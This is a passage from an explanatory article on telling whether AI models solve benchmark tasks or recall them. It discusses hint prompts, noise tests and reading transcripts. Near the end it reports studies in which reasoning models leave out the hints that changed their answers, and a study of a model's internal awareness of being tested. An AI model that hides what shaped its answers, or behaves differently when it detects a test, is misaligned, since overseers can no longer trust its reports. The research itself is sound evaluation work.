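Six agent set-ups, using models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried the task once with each of three prompts. One prompt had no hint about the formula. Another had a false hint that a single ratio of polynomials would work everywhere. The third had a correct hint that different polynomials apply in different regions, but it didn't include the regions or the polynomials.

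| Prompt | Found the complete formula | Found a formula correct in at least one region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hint | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False hint | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| True hint | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

If the true hint helped the agents, it must have done so by narrowing the search, because it could not have reminded them of a published answer. The same effect could raise the score in the told condition of a disguised task. The tester can check this by giving the same hint with the broken version. The full published solution fails there, so a gain would show that the hint helps for some other reason, perhaps by pointing to facts or partial steps that still apply.

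The evidence for the hint's effect is fairly weak. If the hint made no difference, and four of the twelve runs with no hint or a true hint were going to succeed anyway, all four would fall under the same prompt about 6 per cent of the time. Agents given the true hint were also advised to find the boundaries between regions and test on both sides, while those given the false hint were advised to stay away from the boundaries. Zhou and colleagues are therefore comparing whole prompts, not just hints. The result also depends on the scoring rule, since the agents without a hint did best if a formula for one region counts as success.

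Zhou and colleagues also set up two teams in which a lead agent gave tasks to two others and checked their results. Both teams found the complete formula without a hint, though they used more computation than the single agents. The success rate without recognition therefore depends on how much work is allowed as well as on the model, and a tester who allows more time or more agents in one run than in another will get a misleading r.

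Advice in a prompt can lower a model's score even when it is meant to help. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling and packing. When DeepSeek-V3.2's programs used a standard solver for the search, they gave correct results on 43.9 per cent of the instances. The figure fell to 36.5 per cent when the prompt also suggested ways to make the search more efficient. In a told condition, the prompt should therefore name the source problem and add no other advice.

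### Noise as a test of recall

Another way to isolate recognition is to remove so much of the task that nobody could solve it from what remains. Then u is close to zero, the score is roughly r·a, and any success suggests recall.

In the University of Cambridge study *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) did this with problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise. They used 20 old problems and 20 from March 2025, after the five tested models came out. They damaged each problem's text at ten noise levels by adding typing errors, deleting words or cutting off the end. Four researchers with strong coding skills judged that they could not understand any of the problems above a noise level of 0.5.

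| | Old problems | New problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of score at noise level 0.3 | 5% | 49% |
| Noise level at which the models lost half their score | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Solved at noise levels above 0.7 | 122 of 900 | 0 of 900 |

All five models solved one old problem when the text stopped after "Given a signed 32-bit integ". The task was to reverse the digits of an integer, which that fragment does not mention.

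The new problems may also be harder. Without any noise, the models solved about 61 per cent of the old problems and 33 per cent of the new ones. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models solved none of the new problems when they were most damaged. If noise had reduced both scores by the same proportion, the models would have solved new problems in about 65 of the 900 attempts. The attempts are not independent, since they cover only 20 problems, but the contrast is still strong evidence of recall. If a is 0.61, the models recognised very roughly 22 per cent of the most damaged old problems.

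Models sometimes mistook a damaged problem for a famous one. Sendyka and colleagues wrote a problem that asks which of two sorted lists is longer, using much of the vocabulary of a famous problem about finding the median of two sorted lists. All five models solved it when the text was clean. After the researchers damaged the text, none identified the real task. Three answered the famous problem and two wrote unrelated programs. This suggests that the models relied more on familiar problems than on an ability to repair damaged text.

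A rapid drop in score does not show that a problem is new. On questions from the MATH dataset, which dates from 2021, the models lost half their score at a noise level of only 0.19, but they still solved some questions at the highest noise level. Sendyka and colleagues suspect that noise lowers scores more on these questions because they are shorter, but acknowledge that three datasets are too few to explain such differences.

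The noise test also does not measure how often a model would recognize a disguised problem. Noise destroys a problem's structure but leaves some of its original wording, whereas a disguise replaces the wording and keeps the structure. A model that remembers LeetCode problems by their opening phrases would do well with noisy text but might still fail to recognize the same problem rewritten as a story about parcels.

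Testers can't always compare old tasks with new ones. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs in Datalog, a language that answers questions about data by applying logical rules. All 136 of its tasks come from public sources. The researchers decided against sorting the tasks into exposed and clean ones by matching their names with the sources, because they had renamed some tasks more thoroughly than others and the matches would have depended on that renaming. The closest thing to a control is a group of 27 tasks that had no public Datalog solution, but these also cover different subjects from the other 109, and the researchers consider the comparison weak evidence either way.

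### Declaring the comparison in advance

A tester who tries several disguises can easily find a drop in score that isn't real. If five disguises have no effect and the tester checks each at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect is about 23 per cent. Conversely, a developer who wants to show that a score is clean could report whichever disguise lowered it least.

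Angulo and colleagues require the changes to be fixed before scoring, which guards against both. They also want an interval reported with each score. A gap between the scores that chance could explain is no evidence of contamination by familiar patterns, and they call a larger gap "evidence, not proof". With 100 separate attempts at each version, scores of 90 and 55 per cent would give a gap of 35 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 46. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, but it could come from awkward wording as well as from lost recognition.

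A small gap doesn't show that the benchmark is uncontaminated either, if the agent recognized the problem under every disguise on the list. The tester could reduce this problem by also committing to a told condition and a broken version before scoring. Few reports currently include even the simple comparison. Only about 8 per cent of the 38 documents in Angulo and colleagues' audit fully reported a control for this type of contamination.

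### Reading the transcript

Most agents leave a transcript of their reasoning, commands and code, which may show directly that they recognised the problem. DeepSeek-R1, for example, often named graph colouring while solving an everyday version of it. The code can show recognition too. In *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (2025), several programs for a problem about electrical outlets had functions or comments that mentioned a minimum spanning tree, the links of least total length that connect a set of points. This was the right algorithm, but one of the programs, by GitHub Copilot, still failed because of a mistake in the code that read the input. Such mistakes are one reason why *a* can be well below 1.

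Transcripts can also reveal false recognition behind a correct answer. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle, and its solution never used the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Malek and colleagues read o1's solutions to the 97 trivial puzzles and found inappropriate leftovers from the original puzzles in 38, 6 of which had the correct final answer. They could not check o3 and DeepSeek-R1 this way because those models often gave only the answer.

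Many commercial models don't show their full reasoning. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Google's public interface returned reasoning that named Blocksworld and treated the blocks as towers. The prompt had listed the facts about the blocks in no particular order, so the researchers suspected that the model knew about towers from earlier exposure, and they reformulated the problem. But the interface shows only a summary of the reasoning, so a tester might never see a passing remark about a known problem.

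Even a complete transcript can omit what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a tester who sees only the answers will miss most of them. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful hints it received on logic puzzles.

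Suppose an agent recognises half of 100 disguised tasks and mentions the source in 40 per cent of those cases. The source then appears in 20 transcripts, and the agent recognised the problem in 30 of the other 80. If it mentioned the source 90 per cent of the time, 55 transcripts would omit the source, and the agent would have recognised the problem in only 5 of them. The tester can't tell which case applies without knowing how often this agent reports what it recognises. Young's percentages don't establish that rate, because a hint in the prompt is different from a memory that the prompt triggers.

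A tester with access to the model's internal activity could look for signs of recognition there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a similar internal signal in Olmo 3, an open model, to see whether it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Both the signal and the model's remarks about being tested increased after one stage of training. On individual prompts, however, a clear signal did not reliably predict that the model would mention a test. A comparable signal for recognising a source problem might reveal cases that don't show in the transcript, but the tester would first need examples in which the model was known to have recognised the source.

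Detailed reasoning does not prove that a solution is new either. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on questions it had seen in training with its accuracy on questions it had not, removing more and more of its written reasoning before it answers. The gap widens sharply as reasoning is removed, because a model can give a memorised answer without reasoning. With the reasoning intact, the model does well on both kinds of question, so memorisation is harder to detect. This test suits short questions with a single answer. An agent that remembers only the method for a disguised competition still has to write the code and train a model, so removing its reasoning would probably hurt its performance whether or not it had recognised the problem.
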